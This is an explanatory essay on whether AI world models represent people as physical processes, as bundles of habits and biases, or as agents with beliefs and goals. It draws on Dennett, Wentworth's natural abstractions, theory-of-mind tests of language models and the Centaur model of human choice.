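# At What Level of Abstraction Learned World Models Represent the People They Predict

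## Three ways to represent a person

A world model is the set of internal variables and rules that a trained AI system uses to predict what will happen, such as the next frame of a video, the movement of traffic or the next word of a text. To make these predictions, the system keeps track of things that do not appear directly in the data. Much of the data comes from a world with people in it, so a system that predicts this world well must represent them somehow. It could represent them as bodies that obey physiology, as creatures of habit and temperament, or as agents who act on what they believe to get what they want. These descriptions differ in level of abstraction, meaning the kind of variable they use and the detail they leave out. The level bears on whether engineers could learn human values from a model that predicts people, and whether they could get a model to report truthfully the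 information it holds.

The term "world model" has no single technical meaning. Chu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) that computer-vision researchers often apply it to video generators, which they judge by how the frames look. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where systems learn from reward, ask whether the model helps an agent perform its task. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), a world model has to represent what useful prediction and control require, but not every detail of the world. A model of a kitchen, for example, can ignore the grain of the cupboard door.

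### What prediction leaves open

Training for prediction does not determine which variables a model uses. Let *x* be the true state of the world, *o* what the system observes and *z* its internal state. In the notation of Chu and colleagues, the system infers *z* from past observations, moves it forward one step with a learned rule *p*(*z*ₜ | *z*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ), where *a* is an action, and decodes a prediction of *o*ₜ from the result. Training compares the predicted observation with the real one and adjusts the system to reduce the difference. This comparison does not involve *x*, so two systems with different internal variables and identical predictions get the same score. In the extreme case, a system that predicts well may contain nothing worth calling a model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, give the example of a program that predicts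 noughts and crosses perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences.

Experiments with simulated planets show how wide the gap can be. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict orbits. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best matched its outputs. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The search found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, but it found Newton's law every time for a comparison model with access to the true state.

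In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) got a transformer to use sensible variables on a simplified version of the task. Which variables it used depended on how much of the past it was given. When it was given only the last two positions, a linear readout of its internal state recovered the Newtonian forces with an R² of about 0.999. When it was given a hundred, a linear readout recovered the dimensions of the orbit's Keplerian ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. The difference is one of degree, since each network's variables could also be recovered from the other network with an R² of around 0.9. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Forces and ellipses both describe a planet's orbit correctly, and there are many more correct ways to describe a person.

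### Dana and the biscuits

Most evenings at about nine, Dana goes to the kitchen cupboard for biscuits. This afternoon her flatmate moved the biscuits to a drawer and forgot to tell her. At nine Dana will open the cupboard, and a model could predict this in at least three ways.

At the mechanistic level, the model represents Dana as physical or neural processes. It tracks her blood sugar, the firing of cells in her motor cortex, the tension in her legs and arm, and the light that reaches her eyes, and it predicts how these change until her hand closes on the cupboard handle. None of its variables stands for what she wants or thinks.

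A model at the psychological level uses traits, moods, habits and biases, and does not assume that Dana is rational. It can learn from a record of past evenings that she snacks when she is tired, and that at nine in the evening she reaches for that door in that kitchen. Its prediction does not depend on where the biscuits are.

The intentional level describes Dana as an agent. She wants biscuits, believes they are in the cupboard, and does what would get her the biscuits if that belief were true. The prediction is therefore that she will look in the cupboard, even though the biscuits are somewhere else. Psychologists use stories like this in false-belief tasks, where participants say what someone will think or do when their belief no longer matches the facts. These tasks test for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend.

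A model might also use unfamiliar variables, which predict well but have no short translation into human concepts. One such variable might be a weighted mixture of the hour, the lighting and the last dozen things Dana touched.

The descriptions give the same prediction on an ordinary evening but differ when something changes. Suppose the flatmate remembers at eight o'clock and tells Dana about the drawer. The intentional model revises one variable and predicts that she will open the drawer. The habit model still has the same record of past evenings. If Dana opened the cupboard on 19 of the last 20, a crude version still gives a 95 per cent chance that she will open it again. A subtler version, in which a fresh reminder weakens a habit, gives a lower chance, but one above zero. A complete mechanistic model would correctly predict which one she opens by tracing the sound of the flatmate's voice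 into her ear and through the changes it left in her brain.

The intentional model may not have the better prediction here, since people do walk to the old cupboard after hearing about the new drawer. Human observers seem to allow for this. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (2016), Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues told participants about a man in a new job who hears that his office door knob sticks if he turns it counter-clockwise. Participants rated which way he would turn it, from 0 (definitely counter-clockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average was 83 when his door knobs at home turned clockwise. It was 41 when they turned counter-clockwise, so participants leaned slightly towards expecting him to turn the knob the wrong way despite the warning. In a follow-up, the average fell to 33 if he was rushing and rose to 64 if he hesitated first. These figures measure what observers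 expect of the man, not how often real people turn the knob the wrong way.

### Dennett's stances and Marr's levels

Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) is a standard philosophical source for the idea that one thing can be predicted at several levels. Its example is a person trying to predict a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, the person works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This is hopelessly laborious for a chess game, but only this stance can predict a breakdown. From the design stance, the person assumes that each part performs its function and ignores what the parts are made of. From the intentional stance, the person assumes that the machine will make the most rational move given its goals and its information, including any misinformation. Dennett added that a thing counts as an intentional system only in relation to the strategy of someone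 trying to predict it, though he also argued that the intentional stance identifies something real in behaviour.

The mechanistic level matches the physical stance, and the intentional level matches the stance of the same name. The psychological level matches the design stance less closely, because the design stance presumes that parts work as they should, and a bias or a nervous habit may have no function. But Dennett did describe something close to the psychological level. He observed that when a person does something unexpected, we first adjust our view of what the person knew (perhaps they did not hear) or wanted, and doubt their rationality last. If intentional prediction keeps failing and we have a good record of how the person responds, we may fall back on what he called "a species of design stance", which is the kind of prediction a habit model of Dana makes.

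The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers the hardware. An intentional description of Dana is near Marr's computational level, and a mechanistic one is near the implementation level. Some psychological regularities belong at the algorithmic level, since they reflect the procedure her brain uses. In the account that Gershman and colleagues draw on, a habit is a stored average of how rewarding an action has been, which takes little computation to look up but changes slowly, while a plan requires a search through a model of the world.

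Marr's levels also apply to the AI system that predicts Dana, which often causes confusion. The levels used here classify whether the model's variables are about her muscles, her habits or her beliefs. They don't classify the circuitry that carries those variables. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, found that a language model handles false beliefs with machinery it also applies to outdated photographs. Such general-purpose machinery can still carry information about a belief. The levels also don't depend on which description an outside observer finds convenient. An observer may find it convenient to say that a program "knows Dana thinks the biscuits are in the cupboard" when the program holds only a table of times and doors.

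Dennett made a similar distinction for brains. In a later work, summarised in the essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, he held that beliefs and desires mark a real pattern in behaviour. He considered it a separate empirical claim that a matching pattern inside the head produces that behaviour. For an AI system there are two such claims to check, because Dana's behaviour may fit the intentional pattern even if the model that predicts her contains nothing corresponding to it.

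### A working test for the intentional level

A model represents Dana at the intentional level if it has separate variables for her belief and her goal, if either can change while the other stays fixed, and if the two combine to predict what she does in new situations. Two changes to the story give four cases:

| | Dana wants biscuits | Dana has gone off biscuits |
|---|---|---|
| **She thinks they are in the cupboard** | Opens the cupboard | Opens neither |
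| **She thinks they are in the drawer** | Opens the drawer | Opens neither |

A crude habit model predicts the cupboard in all four cases. The requirement about new situations guards against a model that has only stored the table. If a guest with a nut allergy arrives and Dana wants the biscuits out of reach, the same belief should lead her to the same place for a different reason.

Researchers who study animal and human learning apply a similar test to behaviour. According to the review *Hierarchical Action Control*, they count an action as goal-directed when it responds to changes both in what it causes and in the value of the outcome. *Impairments in action–outcome learning in schizophrenia* describes an experiment that changed only the value. People learned which way to push a vending machine for chocolates or for crackers, and then saw cockroaches in the chocolates. In a classic study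 that Gershman and colleagues recount, experimenters put rats off a food by pairing it with illness. Moderately trained rats stopped pressing the lever that had delivered the food, but heavily trained rats kept pressing it. An intentional model would mispredict the heavily trained rats, so a model can pass the working test and still be inaccurate.

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a test for language models in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. A character stands beside a box, with a basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both, and the prompt states what he believes is in them and which fruit he likes. The researchers ran all 243 combinations of belief, desire and actual contents. They compared the model's predictions with a rule that weighs belief, desire and effort, and with simpler rules that ignore one or more of these. The simpler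 rules are needed because the full rule picks the nearby box 85 per cent of the time, so a predictor could match it that often by always answering "box", without considering the character's mind. The researchers then moved the problem to a film festival, replacing the containers with screenings in 5 or 90 minutes and the fruit with genres. If GPT-4o, a model from 2024, used general variables for belief and goal, its answers in the two settings should match, but they correlated at only 0.48.

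The same variables should also work in reverse. If a model assigns a probability to each action given a belief *b* and a goal *g*, Bayes' rule turns this into an inference from the action *a* back to the mind behind it:

*P*(*b*, *g* | *a*) ∝ *P*(*a* | *b*, *g*) × *P*(*b*, *g*)

Cognitive scientists build explicit models of this kind using inverse planning, a method that *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* describes. If Dana walks past the cupboard to the drawer, the model should raise the probability that someone told her, but also assign some probability to her wanting a spoon.

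A trained model may pass the test in some cases and fail it in others. Li and colleagues think many networks combine a world model with rules of thumb, so a single system could predict Dana from habit on a quiet evening and from belief after a conversation. It could also have no model of Dana. In thousands of published stories, somebody moves an object while its owner is out of the room, and a language model could learn that the owner usually looks in the first location. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) calls such a mapping from cues to behaviour associative theory of mind, and uses causal theory of mind only for an understanding of mental states as causes of behaviour. Small changes to a story can reveal that a model relies on associations. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5 passed standard false-belief stories but failed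 altered ones in which the character no longer had a false belief. Later work removed many of these errors by spelling out what the alteration implied.

Altered stories test only the model's answers. To find out whether it has separate variables for belief and goal, researchers have to look inside it. They usually start with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a piece of information in a model's activations, the numbers its units take on as it processes an input. If a probe can tell from the activations alone whether Dana has heard about the drawer, the information is present. But the model may not use it, as Li and colleagues stress, so researchers also intervene. In one early case they cite, a network that predicted the text of product reviews had a single unit that tracked the reviewer's mood, and fixing that unit at different values made the network write positive or negative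 text. Activation patching is a more targeted intervention that replaces an activation with one from another input. A researcher runs the model on the story in which the flatmate tells Dana, saves an activation, and pastes it into a run on the story in which the flatmate says nothing. If the prediction changes from the cupboard to the drawer, that activation helps to cause the answer. For it to count as a belief variable, the same patch should not change what the model predicts about Dana's appetite, or make it predict that she will go to the drawer in a story where she no longer likes biscuits. Probes are also limited because the researcher has to know what to look for, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their own work. If a model represented Dana with unfamiliar variables, every probe researchers thought to train might score only moderately well.

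## The case that models will represent people as agents

There is also a general argument, which doesn't depend on probing or patching an existing model, for expecting models that predict people to represent them at the intentional level. The argument is that beliefs and goals give a very short description of a pattern in people's behaviour, and that a learner with limited capacity will find and use this pattern. Dennett made the best-known case that the pattern is real. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want), has argued that learners tend to find patterns of this kind.

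### The Martians and the stockbroker

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) discusses an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose some Martians are so intelligent that humans are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They see only particles, not brokers or bids, and can calculate days ahead the ink marks that will report the Dow Jones share average, without ever treating anyone as having beliefs. Belief might then be only a convenience for observers who cannot do the physics.

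Dennett replied that the Martians would miss something objective. When a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians predict the exact motion of his fingers and the vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have dialled with the other hand, or someone else could have made the call, and the market would have carried on the same way. Countless different movements would be orders for those shares, and a calculation about particles does not group them together. Dennett added that at some points in social life, only differences in what people believe or want affect what they do next. Dana's kitchen at nine o'clock is roughly such a point. Her next action depends on whether she has learned about the drawer, and it makes little difference whether she learned from a shout, a text message or a note on the fridge.

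Dennett then imagined a contest between a Martian and a human. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer the phone. She says she is glad the caller will be home within the hour and is bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop on the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after working out every event on the way, including the braking that prevents a crash at a junction five miles off. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian, who can't see how anyone could know that the person who went into the shop would get back into the car. The human can ignore the junction because the driver will keep trying to get home and will adjust to whatever traffic there is, braking when necessary.

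The human also needs very little data. Dennett's rule of thumb is to assume that people have true beliefs about things that matter to them and that they have had the chance to learn, and that they want ordinary things such as food and comfort. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a move that Dana did not see. The resulting predictions are often coarse. One might confidently predict that a trader will not buy utilities today, but not which shares he will buy. Dennett also saw that the method could be applied too easily. One could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will not move. But the belief and the desire add no predictive power, because everyone already knew that it would not move.

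The Martians forecast perfectly by stipulation, so they lose no accuracy by ignoring beliefs. The story therefore supports the claims that the pattern exists and that a predictor of roughly human ability would struggle without it. It does not settle whether an AI system would use the pattern, which depends partly on the resources the alternatives would require.

### A description shorter than the data

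Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gave a more exact account, on which data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a bit-by-bit copy, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. His example is a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots, where each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones to form five black bars. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but sending the rule takes far fewer. If nine dots break the rule, the sender can list them as exceptions at about ten bits each, and the message is still much shorter than 900 bits.

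A sender who does not care which dots are wrong can send the rule with an error rate, such as "bars with 25 per cent noise", instead of listing the errors. A pattern can therefore be real even if predictions based on it often fail. On this view, the evenings when Dana knows about the drawer but walks to the cupboard are part of the intentional description's error rate and do not refute the description.

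Dennett used the Game of Life to show how much calculation a predictor can avoid by treating a system as an agent. The game is a grid in which each cell switches on or off according to how many of its eight neighbours are on, and applying this rule predicts the grid perfectly. Patterns in the grid can also form a working computer, which could play chess. An observer could then predict the grid by calculating the state of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, or by working out white's best move. The second method is riskier, since the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine. Dennett thought that treating people as agents avoids just as much calculation. Anyone can predict that a person will duck when a brick flies at them, even though it would be infeasible to trace the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from the eye to the muscles.

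Under this definition, several patterns can be real in the same data. In another of Dennett's examples, two gamblers bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated rule that makes fewer, and both get rich. Which rule is better depends on how much a mistake costs and how much calculation the gambler can do. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) extends this view to agency in general. It treats attributing features such as memory or theory of mind as a form of compression, which people choose for its predictive power in a given context.

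### Comparing agents with devices

In *Agents and Devices*, published in 2018, Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg turned the choice between stances into a calculation. To describe a system as a device is to state which output follows from which input. To describe it as an agent is to state what it optimises and derive its outputs from that. Given a record of behaviour *h*, Bayes' rule compares the two:

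*P*(agent | *h*) / *P*(device | *h*) = [*P*(*h* | agent) / *P*(*h* | device)] × [*P*(agent) / *P*(device)]

They demonstrated the method on an object's path through a small grid world. The method uses only the object's behaviour, not knowledge of what is inside it.

A toy example with Dana shows why evidence can favour describing her as an agent. Suppose her flatmate rotates four foods among four places, giving four possible arrangements, and tells Dana each day's arrangement. Dana always goes to wherever the biscuits are. The device hypothesis gives equal weight to each of the 4⁴ = 256 devices that assign one place to each arrangement. The agent hypothesis gives equal weight to four agents, each wanting a different food. After one evening the hypotheses are tied, because each gave Dana's choice a probability of 1/4. After she has met all four arrangements, only one device in 256 fits the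 record, but one agent in four still does. The evidence favours the agent hypothesis by 64 to 1, so an observer who began with even odds should now be about 98 per cent confident in it. If Dana had gone to the cupboard every time, no single food would have explained her choices, and the evidence would have favoured the device hypothesis.

The result depends on how the observer spreads probability over the devices. "Go to the place that the flatmate pairs with the word *biscuits*" is also a short rule, and an observer who gave it more weight than the other 255 would find a smaller gap. The observer can distinguish this rule from a goal only by seeing Dana in a new kind of situation. If she sees the biscuits in a shopping bag and nobody has said anything, only the goal gives a prediction. By the same arithmetic, a trained network can use one variable for a goal in place of a long table of responses,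 and this saves more when the situations in the data are more varied.

### What survives at a distance

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) gives a further reason to expect networks to learn high-level variables, using trees as its main example. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict the forest without having any single variable that stands for a tree. Yet many neural networks trained only to predict have a neuron, or a simple combination of neurons, that responds to trees. Because this happens across a range of designs and datasets, Wentworth looked for the explanation in the properties of trees themselves.

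Wentworth's explanation begins with how noise hides small details. The exact position of a molecule in a tree has some effect on the surrounding air, but the air's random motion swamps that effect long before it reaches an observer. In an interview for the AI research podcast AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he used the example of billiard balls. Each collision roughly doubles the uncertainty about a ball's direction, so an error of one nanometre would grow to more than the width of a ball in 26 collisions. Nobody can measure the balls perfectly, so their positions soon become unpredictable. Their total energy remains predictable because, without friction, it stays the same. Wentworth has proved a general result of this kind, which he calls the telephone theorem. It shows that in a world where things directly affect only their neighbours, the only information that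 matters at a great distance is information that passes almost perfectly intact from each place to the next.

The second step is that a learner can save capacity by dropping detail. Most of the detail about a tree makes no difference to anything far away, so a short summary of the tree is enough to predict distant things. Wentworth calls the summary a natural abstraction if it keeps everything that matters far away and does not depend much on what counts as "far away". He expects many kinds of learner to arrive at roughly the same natural abstractions, mostly the concepts that humans already use. As evidence, he points out that babies can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples, which would be impossible if they had to choose among all the ways of sorting images into two groups.

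In the third step, Wentworth applies this to people. Very little of what goes on inside Dana's body affects her flatmate next door or the shop that sells her biscuits, so "human" is a natural abstraction too. He thinks a person's values are part of the summary, much as a branching pattern is part of the summary of a tree. Wentworth argues that values can play this role even though evolution put them together haphazardly, from whatever rules of thumb helped our ancestors to reproduce, because the biology of a tree is just as haphazard and "tree" is still a natural abstraction.

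The argument has two gaps. The first, which Wentworth acknowledges in the interview, is that good performance alone does not force a system to use natural abstractions. A network could in principle encrypt its inputs, do all its work on what looks like noise, and decrypt the result. He expects training to favour solutions that still work after small changes to the network or its data, and expects those solutions to use natural abstractions, but this is a conjecture. The second gap is that the argument is much stronger against the mechanistic level than against the psychological one. Noise removes Dana's molecules from the summary, but her tiredness and fixed routines also affect people at a distance.

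### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, made part of the argument precise. They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂. To make them, each uses a latent, a variable that a model infers and does not observe directly, and the two latents may be completely different. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever he has chosen. She can be certain if her latent Λ meets two conditions:

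- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, the observations carry no further information about each other, so *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either observation is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The standard example is a gas at equilibrium. Two well-separated portions of the gas have the same temperature, so a learner can work it out from either one. Once the temperature is known, the molecules in one portion give no further information about those in the other.

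Dana's belief about the biscuits could also be a natural latent. Let *X*₁ be where she goes at nine o'clock and *X*₂ be what she texts to a guest who asks where the biscuits are. If her belief is the only link between *X*₁ and *X*₂, it satisfies mediation. If it can be inferred from either one alone, it satisfies redundancy.

The proof that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's is short. Wentworth and Lorell require Bob's latent to satisfy mediation too, so any information that *X*₁ and *X*₂ share has to pass through it. By redundancy, *X*₁ and *X*₂ share all the information about Alice's latent, so Bob's latent contains it. If Dana's belief is a natural latent, then any model that makes the same predictions and has a mediating latent contains the information about her belief, even if that latent describes her neurons.

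Real people meet the conditions only approximately. Suppose Dana is equally likely to believe the biscuits are in the cupboard or in the drawer, and on one evening in twenty she absent-mindedly goes to the other one. An observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about her belief before seeing her move, and 0.29 bits afterwards. Watching her for the whole evening would leave less uncertainty. The theorem tolerates such errors, but its guarantee weakens as they grow. Mediation can also fail. If Dana is tired, she may both walk slowly and text curtly, so her walk and her text share information that her belief does not explain. Wentworth and Lorell point out that some sets of observations have no natural latent, even an approximate one. Whether people's beliefs and goals usually qualify is an empirical question that the theorem does not settle.

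### From the things people value to their goals

In 2020 Wentworth gave about a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems that learn to predict, including neural networks, would develop a simple embedding of human values, one as easy to locate as a neuron or a direction in a network's activations. Much of his remaining doubt was about how to treat the properties of natural abstractions, since values are a property of people rather than objects themselves, as trees are. Finding the embedding and using it to direct an AI system is a further problem.

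Wentworth later narrowed the claim. He is fairly confident that the things people value are natural abstractions, and less confident that values themselves are. In the interview he says he cares about his trousers, windows and trees, not about fluctuations in quantum fields. In a later comment he explained that his 70 per cent estimate had been for the things people value, together with the general hypothesis about abstractions, and raised it to at least 85 per cent. The original post does refer to values themselves, and Wentworth has conceded that it conveyed the difference poorly.

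The narrower claim gives less support to the intentional level. A model could have clear variables for biscuits, cupboards and drawers, but no variable for how much Dana wants biscuits. The working test requires a variable for the goal, so the case needs a separate reason to expect one.

One reason to expect models to represent people as agents comes from the discussion of Wentworth's post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). The post compares his views with those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects an AI system's concepts to differ more from human ones. In the discussion, one commenter argued that people behave enough like agents for "this person is trying to achieve these goals" to be an efficient shortcut for predicting them. A model that predicts anything closely tied to human behaviour should then contain people's goals as fairly explicit variables. Another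 participant objected that what people pursue often differs from what they say they value. The answer was that a good predictor would represent both, because people's ideas about themselves also influence what they do. Knowing people's goals also helps to predict how they will fall short of them, just as knowing the correct answer to a maths problem helps to predict students' mistakes.

The shortcut argument is the most direct argument for goal variables, and it does not depend on a theorem about noise. It supports only the claim that goals are one useful tool among others for predicting people.

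Around the start of 2026, Wentworth returned to the discussion of the 2024 post and distinguished between having a concept and thinking with it. He thought a concept such as "easy for a human to understand" might be useful to any mind that has to predict humans, though he was not confident. He did not expect an AI system to use the concept in its own thinking as a human does. Similarly, a model could accurately represent Dana's wish for biscuits without having that wish.

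In his annual research update, *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth called natural latents a major foothold but said much remains to be done. Natural latents identify the information a learner has to pass around, but reveal much less about how the learner will represent it. They may show which variables belong in a high-level law without showing the law itself, which for people is the rule that combines a belief and a goal into an action.

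### A predictor with far more capacity

A pattern that is useful to us may not be useful to a predictor with far more capacity. In 2020 Wentworth granted that a physical simulation of every molecule needs no abstractions, because it constantly passes around enormous amounts of information. He argued, however, that no real system would come close to that capacity for the foreseeable future. If that were the only reply, the case for the intentional level would weaken as models got larger.

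In *The Plan* he gives a reason that does not depend on computing power. No observer of a real gas can know its starting state exactly, and collisions multiply any uncertainty. Within a short time, even a superintelligence can do no better than predict from the gas's energy, number of particles and volume. An AI system that reads Dana's messages or watches her kitchen is in a similar position with her neurons. Unlike the Martians, who knew the state of every particle as well as the physics, it does not have the neurons' individual states in its data, and extra computing power will not supply them.

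This is a good reply in defense of high-level description, but unlike a gas, which soon loses almost every trace of its past, people carry traces of theirs for decades. Dana's gait, her choice of words and the time she takes to answer a message may all help predict what she does next, and a short list of her beliefs and goals leaves them out. A larger model could use these details, but it is unclear whether it would add them to its variables for belief and goal or replace those variables with something else.

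Dennett's gamblers offer some support for the first outcome. Brown makes fewer errors than Jones because he has found a second pattern in what Jones treats as noise. Similarly, a larger model might keep its representation of Dana's belief about the biscuits and add a correction for the evenings when she is absent-minded. But a model with enough capacity might instead find variables that predict both kinds of evening without representing the belief separately.

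Natural latents do not rule out the second outcome. If Dana's belief is a natural latent, the larger model's variables must contain the information about it, but that information may be hard to extract. The guarantee requires little, since Wentworth and Lorell's proof allows Bob to use one of the raw observations, such as *X*₁, as his latent. A video of Dana's evening would then count. A viewer could work out where she thought the biscuits were, but no part of the video is a variable for her belief that could change while her goal stayed fixed.

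## The case that models will represent traits, habits and biases

A list of Dana's beliefs and goals leaves out things like her tiredness, her habits and the mistakes she tends to make, so a model that treats her as a rational agent has to count their effects as noise. The case for the psychological level is that much of this noise follows patterns, and that training for prediction rewards a model for learning them. Philosophers debated a version of this decades before large language models existed, when they disagreed about whether everyday talk of beliefs and desires assumes that people are rational.

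### The boy at the lemonade stand

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a reprint of a 1981 essay, describes a boy at a lemonade stand who gives a customer two cents too little change. Stich says the customer's first thought would be that the boy is not yet very good at sums. If Dennett is right that we doubt other people's rationality last, the customer should first wonder whether the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat, but Stich says nobody reacts like this.

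Adults make such mistakes too. In the Wason selection task, which Datteri (2026) also uses to describe this debate, participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must say which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Many choose the vowel and the even number, but only the vowel and the odd number could break the rule. These participants made a mistake in reasoning, and someone watching would not conclude that they misread the instructions or wanted to fail. Anyone who had seen the task before could have predicted which mistake they would make.

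Desires can also be irrational. In an example from Stich, Smith knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives. He stares at a chocolate bar by the till for a minute, then buys it and eats it. An ideally rational agent has only the desires it ought to have, so under a strict reading of Dennett's theory, we cannot say that Smith wants the chocolate.

Dennett suggested that evolution would make people largely rational, because true beliefs help animals survive. Stich replied that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal that falls ill once after eating something and then avoids all similar food will believe that many harmless foods are poisonous, but this policy is safe where other food is plentiful. People also apply rules of thumb that usually work to cases where they fail. If Stich is right, people's errors have recurring causes that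 a predictor can learn.

Stich found two replies in Dennett's writings. The hard line is that intentional description assumes perfect rationality and breaks down when people violate that assumption, so a predictor has to fall back on the design stance. The soft line allows for agents with specified weaknesses in memory or reasoning. Dennett doubted the soft line and compared it to a chess rule permitting a fixed number of illegal moves. He later granted that people learn many generalisations about one another from experience, but insisted that this lore is "laid over a fundamental generative and normative framework".

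Dennett (1981) replied to the lemonade stand example in *Making Sense of Ourselves*. Suppose a glass costs 12 cents, the customer hands over a quarter, and the boy gives back 11 cents. When the customer points out the mistake, we expect the boy to look surprised, blush and hand over two more cents. We expect surprise because we assume he believed the change was right, and a blush because we assume he did not want to cheat. On this reply, assuming the boy is rational lets us predict almost everything he does except the mistake.

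The reply shows that beliefs and desires remain useful for predicting what happens around a mistake, but predicting the mistake itself still requires knowing about the boy's arithmetic. Stich's own theory gives rationality no special role. He thinks we attribute beliefs by comparing other people with ourselves, which is why we understand familiar mistakes more easily than strange ones. His example of a strange one is Otto, who has memorised the rule that he must evacuate the building when a red light flashes. Otto sees the light but does nothing, and explains that it never occurred to him to give the order. Few of us can imagine failing in that way, so we suspect a hidden motive. An AI system has no human mind to compare with other people's, but its training data contain many people's mistakes, and it can learn from them which ones are common.

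### What a patterned mistake is worth

To call someone irrational does not predict anything by itself. It helps only if it comes with some account of when the person goes wrong and how. Researchers who model imperfect agents often skip that account and use a formula in which better actions are more likely:

*P*(*a* | *b*, *g*) ∝ exp(β × *U*(*a*; *b*, *g*))

Here *U* measures how well action *a* would serve goal *g* if belief *b* were true, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. When β is zero the agent chooses at random, and when β is very large it almost never errs. The formula makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, which is often realistic. But none of its variables stands for tiredness or habit, so it can't express that Dana goes wrong mainly when she is tired.

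A small calculation shows how much such a fact can improve prediction. Suppose Dana has known about the drawer for 20 evenings and has walked to the cupboard on five of them. A model with only a belief, a goal and a noise level gives the cupboard a 25 per cent chance every evening, so it needs about 16.2 bits to encode the record of where she went. Suppose also that she was tired on five of the evenings and went to the cupboard on four of those, but on only one of the other 15. A model that also tracks tiredness can encode the same record in about 8.9 bits. Standard language model training minimises the number of bits needed to encode the data, so it would push a network towards the second model if the data revealed when Dana was tired.

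A variable for tiredness takes up capacity, and the network has to infer its value from cues such as a late meeting. But the variable also helps predict how curtly Dana will answer a text and how soon she will go to bed, and it works for other people too. The model still needs the belief variable, because if the flatmate had never mentioned the drawer, Dana would have gone to the cupboard on rested evenings as well.

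### Centaur

Psychology experiments give a large-scale measure of how much pattern there is in people's choices. *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (Binz et al., 2025, *Nature*) introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's open-weight language model Llama 3.1 70B with a small set of additional weights trained on human choices. Its training data, Psych-101, cover 160 experiments, more than 60,000 participants and more than ten million choices, on tasks from gambling to memory. The researchers wrote out each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what the participant saw and what they chose, and trained the model to predict only the choices.

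Centaur predicted the choices of participants it had not been trained on better than models that psychologists had built for particular kinds of task, in all but one experiment. Its average negative log-likelihood, a measure of error per choice, was 0.44, against 0.56 for the psychologists' models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. This means that Centaur typically gave the choice a participant made a probability of about 64 per cent, while the psychologists' models gave it about 57 per cent.

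The researchers also replaced a story about spaceships in one task with a story about magic carpets, added a third option to a task that Centaur had seen only with two, and tested it on a kind of logical reasoning problem that was not in the training data. Centaur still predicted people better than the original Llama did. In a game where the aim was to predict another player's strategy, it was right about humans 64 per cent of the time and about artificial players only 35 per cent. This suggests that it had learned something particular to people, since a general theory of good play should have worked for both.

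However, many of the models Centaur beat already allow for biases, such as a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Centaur's margin over them therefore shows that human choices contain more pattern than psychologists had written into their models, but it does not measure how much accuracy a model loses by treating people as rational agents.

Critics have asked whether Centaur reproduces the processes behind people's choices. In *Centaur: A Model Without a Theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) found that it could repeat 256 digits on a memory test where people can usually repeat about seven. To predict people accurately, Centaur needs some representation of their poor memory, though its own memory need not be poor. It failed to use any such representation on this test.

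In *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?*, Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) changed the instructions given to Centaur. They removed the task description in one version, and in another they told the model always to answer with a particular letter, which a person who understood the instruction would do. On some tasks, Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the psychologists' models did, apparently from regularities in the sequence of past choices.

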